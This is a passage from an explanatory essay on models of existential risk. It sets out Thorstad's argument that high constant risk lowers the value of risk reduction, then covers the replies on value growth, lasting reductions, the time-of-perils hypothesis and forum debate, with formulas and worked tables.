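| This century's risk is 20% | 0.1v | 1v | 10v |
| This century's risk is 2% | 0.01v | 0.1v | 1v |
| This century's risk is 0.2% | 0.001v | 0.01v | 0.1v |

All three cases of constant risk give 0.1v. A tenfold rise in this century's risk alone makes the work ten times as valuable, as most people would have expected, while a tenfold rise in the later risk alone makes it a tenth as valuable. If this century is more dangerous than later ones, the work's value is also no longer limited to that of one century.

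Ord made the same point to Wiblin and colleagues. If later risk will rise or fall regardless of what people do now, then work on existential risk is more important the more risk there is today. Rising later risk makes the whole future less valuable, but higher present risk still makes the work more important. The paradox therefore arises only if a person's estimates of present and later risk rise and fall together.

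Whether r₁ and r₂ should move together depends on the reason for the pessimism. A diplomatic crisis between nuclear powers is a reason to raise r₁ but perhaps not r₂. The discovery that a deadly virus is easy to make is a reason to raise both, because people in later centuries will know how to make it too. The work becomes more valuable whenever r₁ rises by a larger proportion than r₂. If the discovery doubles r₁ and raises r₂ by half, the work becomes a third more valuable.

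The familiar intuition that a bigger danger always deserves more effort fits what Ord calls the *trivial model*, in which the expected value of the future is (1 − R) × A. R is the total risk that humanity never reaches its full potential, and A is the value of reaching it. Because A is fixed, a larger danger means there is more to gain. Sittler objects that this model counts a civilisation that flourishes for 1,000 centuries and then dies out as a complete failure. R is also very hard to estimate, as is any one project's effect on it, and people are tempted to use this century's risk instead of R.

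Sittler also offers the best argument for setting r₁ and r₂ equal. It uses Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where most balls are harmless but a black one would destroy civilisation. If the urn never runs out, every century brings new dangers, however well people have learnt to handle the old ones. But if most of the risk comes from a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, constant risk is implausible, because a civilisation that had survived them for a thousand centuries would almost certainly have brought them under control.

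A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper objected that constant risk makes extinction eventually certain, and so sharply limits the value of reducing risk from the outset. That is true, and Thorstad would hardly deny it. To use the model, pessimists have to state what they expect to happen after this century, though the model gives them no reason to believe that risk is constant.

### The consequences Thorstad drew

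Many people object that *consequentialism*, the view that people should do whatever has the best results, demands too much. The traditional worry was that the rich would have to give most of their money to the poor. Some philosophers now think it demands even more, because the future is so large that people might have to neglect present poverty and injustice for its sake. *High risk, low reward* argues that high existential risk weakens this newer worry. If humanity probably has a short future, preventing extinction and saving for later generations both achieve less, and consequentialists may do better to help people alive now.

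Thorstad also applies the result to *longtermism*, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define roughly as the view that the best options in today's most important decisions are those that do the most for the far future. Longtermists often cite preventing extinction as their main example, but those who expect a high risk in every century may need a different one.

Some opponents of longtermism rely on *pure time preference*, the practice of discounting welfare merely because it comes later. Thorstad's third consequence is that a high risk of extinction would have much of the same effect, even without pure time preference. By Sittler's formula, half of the expected value of the future falls within the next 69 centuries if the risk is a constant 1% per century, and within about three centuries if it is 20%.

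All three consequences require the risk to stay high in later centuries. If the only reason to discount future welfare is the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it, then a risk of 20% in every century means that welfare a thousand years from now should get 11% of the weight of welfare today. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each of the next nine, it should get 79%.

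## Growth in value and lasting reductions: tests of the model in 2022 and 2023

A relative reduction f is worth f·v at any level of constant risk only if every century has the same value and the action protects just one of them. Thorstad dropped each of these assumptions in turn. Future centuries could be worth more than ours because they may have more people, living longer and better lives, and an institution founded today might still be preventing catastrophes in 300 years. Both changes make it more valuable to reduce existential risk. They also make a reduction worth less to a pessimist, who thinks risk is high, than to an optimist, whereas in the original model the level of risk made no difference.

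### When later centuries are worth more

To see why growth changes the result, take again the shield that works perfectly for one century and then fails. It moves the whole schedule of danger back by a century. A catastrophe that would have struck in the fifth century strikes in the sixth instead, and humanity gains the fifth. The shield is therefore worth whatever the century that would have been humanity's last is worth. A partial reduction is worth a fraction f of that:

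value of the action = f × average value of the century in which catastrophe would strike

The average weights each century by the chance that catastrophe strikes in it, which is r for the first century, r(1 − r) for the second, r(1 − r)² for the third and so on.

If every century is worth v, the date of the catastrophe makes no difference and the action is worth f·v. If value grows, the final century is worth more the later it comes, and a high risk makes it come sooner. Catastrophe strikes on average in the fifth century if the risk is 20% per century, and in the 500th if it is 0.2%.

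With linear growth, the only kind that Ord and Sittler considered, the Nth century is worth N·v. It is worth N²·v with quadratic growth and N³·v with cubic growth. By the formulas in *High risk, low reward*, a relative reduction f, lasting one century, is then worth

- linear growth: f·v/r
- quadratic growth: f·v(2 − r)/r²
- cubic growth: f·v(6 − 6r + r²)/r³

For a 10% relative reduction this gives:

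| | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% | Risk of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

If value grows linearly, a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% values the same relative reduction at a hundredth of what an optimist who puts it at 0.2% does. The difference grows to a factor of about 11,000 with quadratic growth and 1.2 million with cubic growth. Doubling the risk halves the average time to catastrophe. This halves the value of humanity's last century if growth is linear, and cuts it to about a quarter if growth is quadratic and about an eighth if it is cubic.

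Thorstad concludes that pessimism is among the main obstacles to astronomical value. That is right as a comparison between pessimists and optimists, but growth in value also greatly strengthens the pessimist's case for reducing risk. If value is constant, the $10 billion programme that cuts the risk by a thousandth costs $12.50 per year of life. At a risk of 20%, cubic growth lowers that to about two cents for the equivalent of a year of life today. A pessimist who believes in such growth has a much weaker case than an optimist who does, but a much stronger case than anyone who expects constant value, whether optimist or pessimist.

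The case for cubic growth comes from space settlement. *High risk, low reward* takes it from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who considers a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a fixed speed and settles every habitable planet it reaches, so that the volume of settled space grows with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that this growth would continue indefinitely. Demographers' best models project a shrinking human population, and even a spacefaring people would have to be unusually intent on expansion to keep spreading in every direction for many centuries.

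He also points out that the expansion would have to begin soon. If value stays at v for ten centuries before cubic growth starts, then at a risk of 20% per century humanity has an 11% chance of surviving until then, and the action's value falls from the 60.5v in the table to 6.6v. If growth starts after a hundred centuries, it adds almost nothing, and the action is worth 0.1v again. An optimist who puts the risk at 0.2% loses about 2% of the value with the shorter delay and 18% with the longer one.

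Population growth could count against work on existential risk. In a 2022 forum discussion, Thorstad described research by the economist Maya Eden on models in which the population has room to grow for a long time. In these models, starting the growth early can be very important, for example by raising children or investing in the economy. If existential risk work draws people and money away from these activities, that work becomes less valuable relative to the alternatives.

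### Exponential growth

Suppose now that each century is worth a times as much as the one before. The formula in *High risk, low reward* applies the factor to the present century too, so that the Nth century is worth aᴺ·v. After some simplification, a relative reduction is worth

f·v·a·r/(1 − a + a·r)

as long as a is less than 1/(1 − r). At that threshold the expected total becomes infinite, just as in Ng's 1991 formula when welfare grows as fast as the chance of survival shrinks.

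The threshold is low. At a risk of 20% per century it is 1.25, so growth of 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year, is enough to make the sum infinite. Thorstad cites a forecast that income per person will grow by 2.1% a year over this century, which multiplies it by eight. If value grew at that rate forever, the sum would be infinite at any risk below about 87% per century. The future would then have infinite expected value whether or not anybody reduced the risk, so we could not find the value of the reduction by subtracting one expected value from the other.

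Below the threshold, reducing risk is worth much less. If value grows each century by the same percentage as the risk per century, a 10% reduction is worth 0.6v when both are 20%, 1.1v when both are 10% and 10.1v when both are 1%. Thorstad likens this to quadratic growth, but the figures are much closer to those for linear growth, which are 0.5v, 1v and 10v. His appendix also describes the growth rates as annual at one point, but the formula treats them as rates per century, and 20% a century is only about 0.18% a year.

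Thorstad's main objection is that endless exponential growth is implausible. Growth has been exponential for only a few recent centuries, after millions of years of slower growth, and he says no economist expects it to continue indefinitely. At 2.1% a year, today's average income of $12,000 would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 11,000 years. He adds that wealth is a poor measure of value: Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad but surely not a million times better off. Value could still grow exponentially if a richer world always had a proportionally larger population, but most economists think this relationship no longer holds and may never hold again.

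These objections are compatible with a burst of exponential growth that ends. Suppose that value multiplies by eight in each of the next three centuries and then stays at 512v. A 10% reduction is worth about 27v at a risk of 20% and 51v at 0.2%. Both figures are hundreds of times the 0.1v of the constant-value model, and the optimist's is less than twice the pessimist's. Once growth has stopped, it no longer matters much whether catastrophe comes in the tenth century or the thousandth. The enormous penalties for pessimism in Thorstad's table therefore come from growth that continues for as long as humanity does, and they largely disappear if value rises quickly and then levels off.

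### When value shrinks or people discount it

The formula for exponential growth also works when a is below 1, although Thorstad applies it only to growth. a could be below 1 because the population falls, because life gets worse, or because people apply pure time preference on top of the chance of extinction, which r already covers. In these cases the paradox disappears, and a higher risk makes a given relative reduction more valuable, as most people would expect. The table gives the value of a 10% reduction this century.

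| Yearly discount, or yearly fall in value | a per century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.095v | 0.067v | 0.017v |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.066v | 0.016v | 0.002v |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.010v | 0.001v | 0.0001v |

The shield again shows why. It gives humanity back the century that would have been its last, and if later centuries count for less, that century is worth more when it comes early. In the formula, the discount has already shortened the future that counts, so a higher risk shortens it only a little more. With a discount of 1% a year, the value of the work is almost proportional to the risk, as it is for a one-off danger.

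A discount of this kind restores the ordinary intuition that a bigger danger deserves more effort, but it also means the value of the work is always below f·v. An economist who discounts welfare by 1% a year can consistently hold that intuition, but cannot also think that reducing the danger for one century has astronomical value.

*High risk, low reward* cites falling population as a reason to doubt cubic growth, but falling population also weakens the article's main conclusion. If population and value halve every century, a 10% reduction in risk is worth about 0.017v when the risk is 20% and 0.002v when it is 2%, so pessimism makes the work more than eight times as valuable. Like exponential growth, this decline could not last forever, since it would reduce eight billion people to one person after 33 centuries. But at a risk of 20%, only the first few centuries affect the result much.

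### Reductions that last

The other assumption to relax is that an action protects only one century. If people could remove all the risk for N centuries, the same risks would start N centuries later, and if every century has the same value v, the gain would be N·v. Thorstad finds it plausible that an international institution could reduce risk for several centuries, but a gain of several times v is still far from astronomical.

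He then considers a permanent reduction, which cuts the risk in every century from r to (1 − f)r. With constant value, the future is worth v(1 − r)/r before the cut. Putting (1 − f)r in place of r gives its worth afterwards, and the difference is

v·f/((1 − f)·r)

If the risk is 20%, permanently cutting it by 10% brings it to 18% and raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.56v, a gain of five-ninths of v, the value of one century. Permanently cutting it by 90% brings it to 2% and raises the value to 49v, a gain of 45v. The gain has no upper limit, because permanently eliminating the risk would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do this.

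Most real measures probably last for some time and then fail. The same algebra covers them: a cut that lasts N centuries achieves a share of the permanent gain equal to

1 − (1 − (1 − f)r)ᴺ

This is the chance that humanity dies out within those N centuries in spite of the cut. For a 10% reduction, the gains are:

| How long the reduction lasts | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
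| 1 century | 0.10v | 0.10v | 0.10v |
| 10 centuries | 0.48v | 0.92v | 0.99v |
| 100 centuries | 0.56v | 4.7v | 9.2v |
| For ever | 0.56v | 5.6v | 56v |

The longer a reduction in risk lasts, the more valuable it is to the optimist relative to the pessimist. A protective institution is useful only while there are people to protect, and the pessimist expects extinction soon. If the reduction lasts only one century, its value doesn't depend on the level of risk. If it lasts ten centuries, it is worth about twice as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%, and if it lasts forever, it is worth a hundred times as much.

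Thorstad questions whether institutions founded today, or their descendants, will still be fighting risk millions of years from now. This matters much more to the optimist, for whom most of the gain from a permanent reduction comes from the distant future. At a risk of 20%, by contrast, an institution that collapses after ten centuries has already delivered 86% of the gain that a permanent one would.

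The gap between optimists and pessimists is even wider when reductions are measured in percentage points. Permanently cutting risk by one point is worth about a quarter of v if the risk starts at 20%, and 50v if it starts at 2%. For a pessimist, a cut is worth a very large amount only if it is both permanent and nearly complete. For example, a permanent cut of 99%, which amounts to ending the dangerous period at once, would take a 20% risk down to 0.2% and be worth 495v.

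### The Rethink Priorities study

In October 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, which covers many more combinations of risk, growth and persistence and comes with code that lets readers enter their own numbers. The study measures time in years because hundred-year steps cannot represent short-lived measures, such as a law restricting computing power for AI that a new government is likely to overturn after five years. Other measures, such as a shield in space against asteroids, might work for thousands of years.

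The study combines five paths for value with four for risk. Value can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follow a *logistic* curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a cap, reflecting the limited amount of matter that humanity can ever reach. Risk can stay constant, decay gradually towards a low floor, fall sharply after one dangerous period, as in the time of perils, or be high during two separate periods, each followed by a safer one. Muñoz Morán calls the dangerous periods *great filters*, following the economist Robin Hanson's term for obstacles that a civilisation must get past to last a long time. With two filters, humanity might get through the dangers of advanced AI and much later face another threat, such as a dying sun or hostile aliens.

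Muñoz Morán works through one example in full, in which the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for a century and 0.01% a year afterwards, and an action halves the risk for the first five years. The action adds value equivalent to 28.6 years of the present world. A risk of 0.2229% a year gives a one in five chance of extinction over the century, since 0.997771¹⁰⁰ is about 0.8. In describing the example, Muñoz Morán mistakenly calls this the chance of survival, but a footnote to the same passage is correct.

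The calculation uses the correct 80% and its result holds up, but it assumes that the universe ends after 10,000 years. This limit matters, although Muñoz Morán suggests that it makes little difference. At a risk of 0.01% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving beyond 10,000 years, and without the limit the same action is worth about 45 years. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year for ever, the action would be worth only 2.5 years.

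The study's main comparison uses a much smaller action, which cuts the yearly risk by a ten-thousandth of its level. At a yearly risk of 0.2229%, a cut of 0.01 percentage points would be about 450 times as large. The table gives the value of the small cut if it lasts 50 years, measured in years of the world as it was in 2023.

| | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
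| Constant risk | 0.0047 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 1,800 |
| Decaying risk | 0.0050 | 0.031 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 2,030 |
| One dangerous period | 0.088 | 9.1 | 1,820 | 546,000 | 86,200 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.073 | 7.4 | 1,470 | 441,000 | 69,900 |

The figures for constant risk match a risk of about 20% per century. The choice of growth path matters far more than anything else when the danger is temporary: with one dangerous period, cubic growth makes the action about six million times as valuable as constant value does. (Muñoz Morán's text has 11 million, which does not fit the table. It also puts the largest value for actions lasting up to 50 years at two billion, where the table has 546,000.)

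The ranking of the two fastest growth paths also depends on whether the risk stays high. If it does, logistic growth gives about 500 times as much value as cubic growth, because most of the logistic growth happens while humanity still has a good chance of being alive. If the danger passes, cubic growth gives more, because humanity may then survive long enough for value to rise far beyond the logistic cap.

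Decaying risk is barely better than constant risk in the table, but this result depends on how fast the risk decays. Muñoz Morán warns that it also depends on how far into the future the calculation runs.

If an action reduces risk for 50 years, adding a second dangerous period lowers its value by about 18% (the text gives 25%). But if the reduction lasts 2,000 years, a second dangerous period raises the action's value by about 22%, because the reduction protects humanity during both periods. So expecting more danger later can make an action more or less valuable, depending on whether its effect lasts until then.

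Each extra year that the small cut in risk lasts adds less value than the one before. With constant risk and value, the cut is worth 0.0001 of a year if it lasts one year, 0.0047 if it lasts 50, 0.030 if it lasts 500 and 0.044 if it lasts 2,000. Making it permanent would add only about another 1%, since humanity has about a one in 90 chance of surviving 2,000 years at a risk of 20% per century. The study does not repeat the calculation for an optimist, but applying the same formula to a risk of 2% per century gives 0.0050 for the 50-year cut, hardly more than at 20%, and 0.165 for the 2,000-year cut, almost four times as much.

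Muñoz Morán suggests that few actions will reduce risk for more than 50 years, because political and technological changes erode their effects. Someone else might also have done the same thing a few years later, which makes it unclear how much of the lasting effect to credit to the first actor. The 50-year figure is a guess, and Muñoz Morán calls for better evidence. If the figure is roughly right and value is constant, the level of a constant risk hardly affects what a relative reduction is worth, and the paradox is weak for most real projects. If value grew linearly or faster, the paradox would remain strong even for a reduction that lasts a single year.

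The value is finite in all 20 scenarios, because the risk never falls to zero and value never grows exponentially without a cap. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, the shorter public version of the study, infers that a tiny credence in any one scenario cannot overshadow all the others. That does not follow, because a finite value can still be large enough to dominate. If the cut in risk lasts 50 years, a one-in-a-million credence in cubic growth after a single dangerous period adds 0.55 of a year to the cut's expected value. That is more than a hundred times the 0.0047 of a year that the same cut is worth with constant risk and constant value.

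## If risk is high now and low later: the debate from 2022

Growth in value and lasting protection both help the pessimist, but the simplest way to hold that risk is high today and that reducing it has astronomical value is to expect the danger to pass. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, he imagined civilisations on many planets that discover science, quickly acquire the power to destroy themselves, and then either limit that power or perish. Thorstad modelled the idea in 2022 and found that it can support the astronomical value thesis if the danger is short and near-perfect safety follows. He doubted that anyone had given good reasons to expect this. In the abstract of his working paper he called the hypothesis "probably false", but in *High risk, low reward* he concluded only that the arguments for it were inconclusive.

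### The gain from one safer century

Suppose the risk is r in each of the next N centuries, counting this one, and a much lower r_l in every century after that. When the perilous period ends, the expected value of the future is, by the same sum as before,

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

which is 999v if r_l is 0.1%.

Now take an action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. It removes f·r of risk, so its value is f·r times the value of surviving this century. Survival secures this century and gives humanity a chance at the other perilous ones, which together are worth

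v + v(1 − r) + … + v(1 − r)^(N−1) = v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r

Humanity also reaches safety if it survives the other N − 1 perilous centuries, which adds (1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE. Multiplying both parts by f·r gives

gain = f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·V_SAFE

The first term is the value the action adds during the perilous period, and it cannot exceed f·v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of safety. Only this second term can become very large, and Thorstad calls it the crucial factor. If the danger lasts one century, the formula reduces to f·v·r₁/r₂, the same result as when risk differs between this century and later ones.

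With a risk of 20% in each perilous century, a 10% cut this century is worth:

| Risk after the perilous period | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

In their prose, the working paper and the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* give a value of 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and their tables give 16.

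Ten more perilous centuries lower the action's value about as much as a tenfold rise in the later risk would, because humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries at a 20% risk per century. After 50 perilous centuries the crucial factor is close to zero, and the action is worth about as much as it would be if the danger never ended.

*High risk, low reward* compares two people to make this intuitive. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long and happy life if they survive. This person should spend a great deal to survive the weekend. The other faces the same daily risk for a whole year and has practically no chance of surviving it, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy the few days they probably have left.

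The comparison works because the precaution protects a single day. Someone who could lower the danger on every day of the year, or end it early, would have more reason to try. If the time of perils lasted ten centuries and later risk were 0.1%, a 10% cut in risk throughout that time would be worth about 30v, compared with 2.8v for the same cut in this century alone. If it lasted five centuries, with the same later risk, ending it one century early would be worth about 80v, roughly ten times as much as a 10% cut in this century alone. Someone who expects a long time of perils should therefore care more about shortening it than about getting through the present century.

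### When more pessimism raises the value

In the time of perils model, pessimism about the perilous centuries can raise or lower the value of reducing risk. A higher r gives the action more risk to remove now, but it also makes humanity less likely to survive the N − 1 dangerous centuries that follow. The crucial factor is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), whose slope has the same sign as 1 − N·r, so it rises until r reaches 1/N and then falls. The table gives the value of a 10% cut this century if the later risk is 0.1%.

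| Risk in each perilous century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0v | 1.0v | 0.9v | 0.8v |
| 5% | 4.8v | 4.1v | 3.2v | 1.9v |
| 10% | 9.0v | 6.6v | 3.9v | 1.4v |
| 20% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 50% | 25v | 3.2v | 0.2v | 0.1v |
| 80% | 16v | 0.2v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The value of the work peaks when humanity's chance of getting through the whole perilous period is 25% if the period lasts two centuries, or 33% if it lasts five. For longer periods, this figure approaches 37%. As a rough rule, becoming somewhat more pessimistic should lead people to value the work more if they think humanity has better than about a one in three chance of reaching safety, and less if they think the chance is much lower.

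Ord is in the first group. In *The Precipice* he puts the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe at about one half. At a steady risk of one in six per century, that corresponds to a perilous period of about four centuries. For a period of that length, the value of a given relative reduction in risk peaks when the risk is 25% per century. So if Ord raised his estimate from one in six to one in five for each of those centuries, he should value that reduction slightly more.

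Thorstad overlooked this when he posted a version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that optimists about current risk should care more about reducing it than pessimists do, so critics who call the risk small are making the wrong argument. A commenter worked out the slope and pointed out that, at a risk of one in six, the claim fails for any time of perils shorter than 600 years. If the time of perils is short, showing that current risk is small does weaken the case for reducing it.

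### Wisdom, wealth and space

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. A pessimist who expects it to fall needs a reason to think that people will soon learn to control what they invent. Thorstad examines three such reasons and leaves aside a fourth, that advanced AI might end the danger.

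The first reason, Sagan's own, is that humanity may grow wiser. Ord develops it by comparing humanity to an adolescent who can still acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither author explains why this growth should be fast or how much safety it would bring. He argues that even a single world government would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as the largest nations have now, because each of them already looks after 5% or more of the world's people. Commissioners for future generations and citizens' assemblies can make governments more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

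The figure of twenty leaves out part of what unity would do. A united world would have no great-power wars or arms races, which would remove some dangers altogether, regardless of how large a population each government cared about. Improvements can also multiply, so if unity cut risk twentyfold and better institutions cut it tenfold, a 20% risk would fall to 0.1%. Thorstad allows that a combination of virtues might be enough and says only that nobody has made the case in detail. One forum commenter thought people could probably build very stable, self-correcting institutions by organising themselves in new ways, but agreed that such institutions were still far out of reach.

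Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best. It comes from a 2020 working paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In his model, some people produce consumption goods, C, and others produce safety, H. The output of each sector depends on its workers and its technology. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

where δ̄ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk and β how strongly safety work lowers it. If both sectors grow in step and ε equals β, the risk stays the same, and if ε is larger, growth makes the world more dangerous. The risk falls only if people move workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner argues that they should do this as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption adds less and less to their lives, while the lives they could lose become more valuable. If consumption does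 not raise the risk much faster than safety work lowers it, the best allocation eventually drives the risk towards zero exponentially, and humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years. The risk first rises and then falls, as pollution does in the *environmental Kuznets curve*, a pattern some economists find as countries grow rich.

Thorstad objects that most pessimists fear engineered diseases and AI, which come from new technology, not consumption. Aschenbrenner proves nothing about risks that technology causes directly, and safety technologies can themselves be dangerous. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it, which is why Ord opposes developing one. Thorstad adds that governments will not choose the best allocation, because each country would rather let others pay to protect the world.

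The best reply is that Aschenbrenner's mechanism does not depend on the source of the danger. Richer people have more to lose and can afford more protection against any threat, as long as protection is possible. Underspending need not defeat the argument either. If governments always provided a quarter of the ideal amount of safety, the risk would be higher by a factor of 4^β at every date, but it would still fall, so the perilous period would be longer but not permanent. A longer perilous period reduces the value of cutting risk, however, as the first table shows, so the argument supports astronomical value only if the turn towards safety comes within a few centuries.

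The case for space settlement is that a catastrophe on one planet would spare the others. Thorstad grants that asteroids and volcanoes are unlikely to strike two planets in the same century, but Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes over the next hundred years at only one in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. An engineered virus or a hostile AI might well follow the settlers to Mars. Only settlements many light-years apart would have years of warning, and those are millennia away. To reduce the total risk from 20% to 0.01%, settlement would have to prevent all but one in 2,000 of the catastrophes that now threaten us.

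A forum commenter thought Thorstad underrated how fast people could spread, since there would be over a million colonies after 20 centuries if each founded one more per century. Thorstad replied that settling a million planets in that time seemed too fast, because the nearest star system is more than four light-years away. The commenter answered that asteroids and artificial habitats would serve as well as planets, and that perhaps ten colonies would be enough to protect against any disaster not deliberately aimed at all of them. Another commenter pointed out that settlement would help against accidental laboratory leaks, which may be a large part of the pandemic risk. Both points are good, but they leave out deliberate attacks, and some scholars expect space settlement to make war more likely. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of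 the underlying problem but takes the problem itself seriously. He suspects that existential risks are multiplying so fast that humanity will not last long unless it finds a way to change the situation completely.

### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Thorstad posted the argument on the forum in August 2022, and the discussion soon turned to what people should expect about later risk before they consider any particular mechanism.

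Several commenters thought constant risk was a strange default. They argued that a larger and more widely scattered population should be harder to wipe out, and that a civilisation that wants to survive will keep spending on safety until more of it costs too much. One of them wrote that engineers have cut the failure rates of aircraft and rockets enormously, and that a civilisation ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane. The same commenter found even a later risk of 0.01% absurdly high, because it makes survival for ten billion years practically impossible.

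*The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post, argued that the chance of catastrophe is a reason to discount future lives. In a comment on the post, Shulman (2022) listed more specific reasons to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Cheap detectors and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, local production would let survivors rebuild after a war, and advanced technology could enforce treaties for billions of years. Shulman describes what a safe world might look like, but says less about how likely people are to build one before a catastrophe happens.

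In another comment, Thorstad agreed that a steeply falling risk has much the same effect as a time of perils, perhaps on slightly weaker assumptions. But he asked why the risk should fall if technology drives it and technology is advancing rapidly. The speed of the fall also matters. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of never dying out. If it falls for a while and then levels off anywhere above zero, extinction is practically certain eventually, though it may take a very long time.

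Thorstad also argued that the time of perils is unlikely on its face. According to the hypothesis, the risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, and will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there for ever. Few quantities in nature behave like this, so without a positive argument he would give the hypothesis a probability of less than one in a million. A commenter replied that every alternative is surprising too. Humanity has survived for a very long time, so the risk must have been low in the past. If pessimists are right that it is high now, it has already risen sharply once, and the plausible options are that it stays high for ever or comes down again. The commenter saw no reason to think the first much more likely than the second, and offered Thorstad a bet at 2,000 to one that within ten years he would consider the time of perils more likely than not.

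The risks individuals face seem to favour the view that existential risk would return to normal after a period of high danger. People who catch a dangerous infection or survive a shooting face a high risk of death for a short time and then go back to roughly their old level. Almost nobody faces a one in four chance of death again and again. The analogy suggests that later existential risk would be about 0.01% per century, which is Ord's estimate of the natural risk and the bottom row of the first table. It doesn't support a much lower figure, since patients rarely end up safer than they were before they fell ill.

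Another commenter objected that the choice between "high for ever" and "high, then low" leaves out too much. Risk might climb steadily, swing up and down, or drift at random. If it swings regularly, periods of high risk will keep coming back. If large jumps are rare, the high level that followed the last jump will probably persist. And Thorstad has to reject only one version of "high, then low", in which the danger is short and very low risk follows. The first commenter conceded that leaving out oscillation was a serious mistake, but still thought that such general considerations could lower the probability of the time of perils by a factor of a thousand at most.

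The result depends heavily on whether the danger returns. Suppose the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, but returns to 20% every tenth century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 0.8v, instead of 160v. If the danger returns only once in a hundred centuries, the cut is worth about 8v. So a pessimist has to believe both that the danger will pass and that nothing comparable will replace it.

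The objector added that the exercise was of limited use, because these risks come from technology and nobody can predict them from the shapes of curves. That seems right. Neither side's general arguments justify a probability as extreme as one in a million. Thorstad accepted that even a probability that small could be enough for astronomical value, so it matters how people average over different hypotheses about later risk.

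The commenters also disputed what pessimism means. One reader doubted that the people whose estimates Thorstad cites thought the risk was anything like 20% in every century. Thorstad agreed that the term was misleading. In an early draft he had defined pessimism as a view about this century only, but then he had to keep repeating that the models assumed constant risk, and readers complained. He added that the paper can be read as advice to pessimists to believe in a time of perils. On that reading the argument is hard to dispute, but much less of a challenge to people like Ord, who already believe in one.

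### Longtermism, discounting and what morality demands

Thorstad's conclusions about longtermism, discounting and the demands of morality all change if the period of high risk is short. Greaves and MacAskill's full definition of longtermism requires that, in the most important decisions, every option that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. If risk stays at 20% per century, a fifth of the benefit from making this century safer comes within the century itself, and only about a tenth comes more than a thousand years from now. If it instead falls to 0.1% per century after two perilous centuries, about 99% of the benefit comes after the first thousand years.

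*High risk, low reward* connects this with a dilemma for longtermists. If they are optimistic about the future, ways to improve it are harder to find, and if they are pessimistic, preserving it is less important. People who believe in the time of perils avoid the dilemma because they are pessimistic about the next few centuries but optimistic about the rest. Much therefore depends on whether the time of perils hypothesis is true. In the forum post, Thorstad called this one of the most crucial research questions facing humanity, at least for pessimists.

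A time of perils has a similar effect on discounting. Under constant risk, the discount for possible extinction compounds for ever, but in a time of perils it compounds for N centuries and then almost stops. With two perilous centuries, all later welfare loses about 36% of its weight, and little more for a long time afterwards. This discount is far too small to keep the far future from dominating today's decisions.

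High risk makes consequentialism less demanding, which Thorstad calls welcome news for consequentialists. But if the time of perils is short, the full demand to spend heavily on reducing the risk returns, because people alive now would be among the few who could secure an enormous future. Hoping that they are not in this situation gives consequentialists no reason to believe that they aren't.

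## Billion-year futures and uncertainty about later risk, 2023 to 2026

The constant-risk model and the time of perils model both assume certainty about how risky later centuries will be. Nobody has that certainty, and from 2023 the argument between Thorstad and his critics was mostly about what follows from not having it. It began with his *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, which the journal *Ethics* accepted. The paper examines other people's published estimates to show why they come out so high, and it sets the time of perils aside except for a short passage near the end. His critics returned to the time of perils, replying that even a modest chance that the danger will pass is enough to make surviving this century enormously valuable.

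### What a billion years requires

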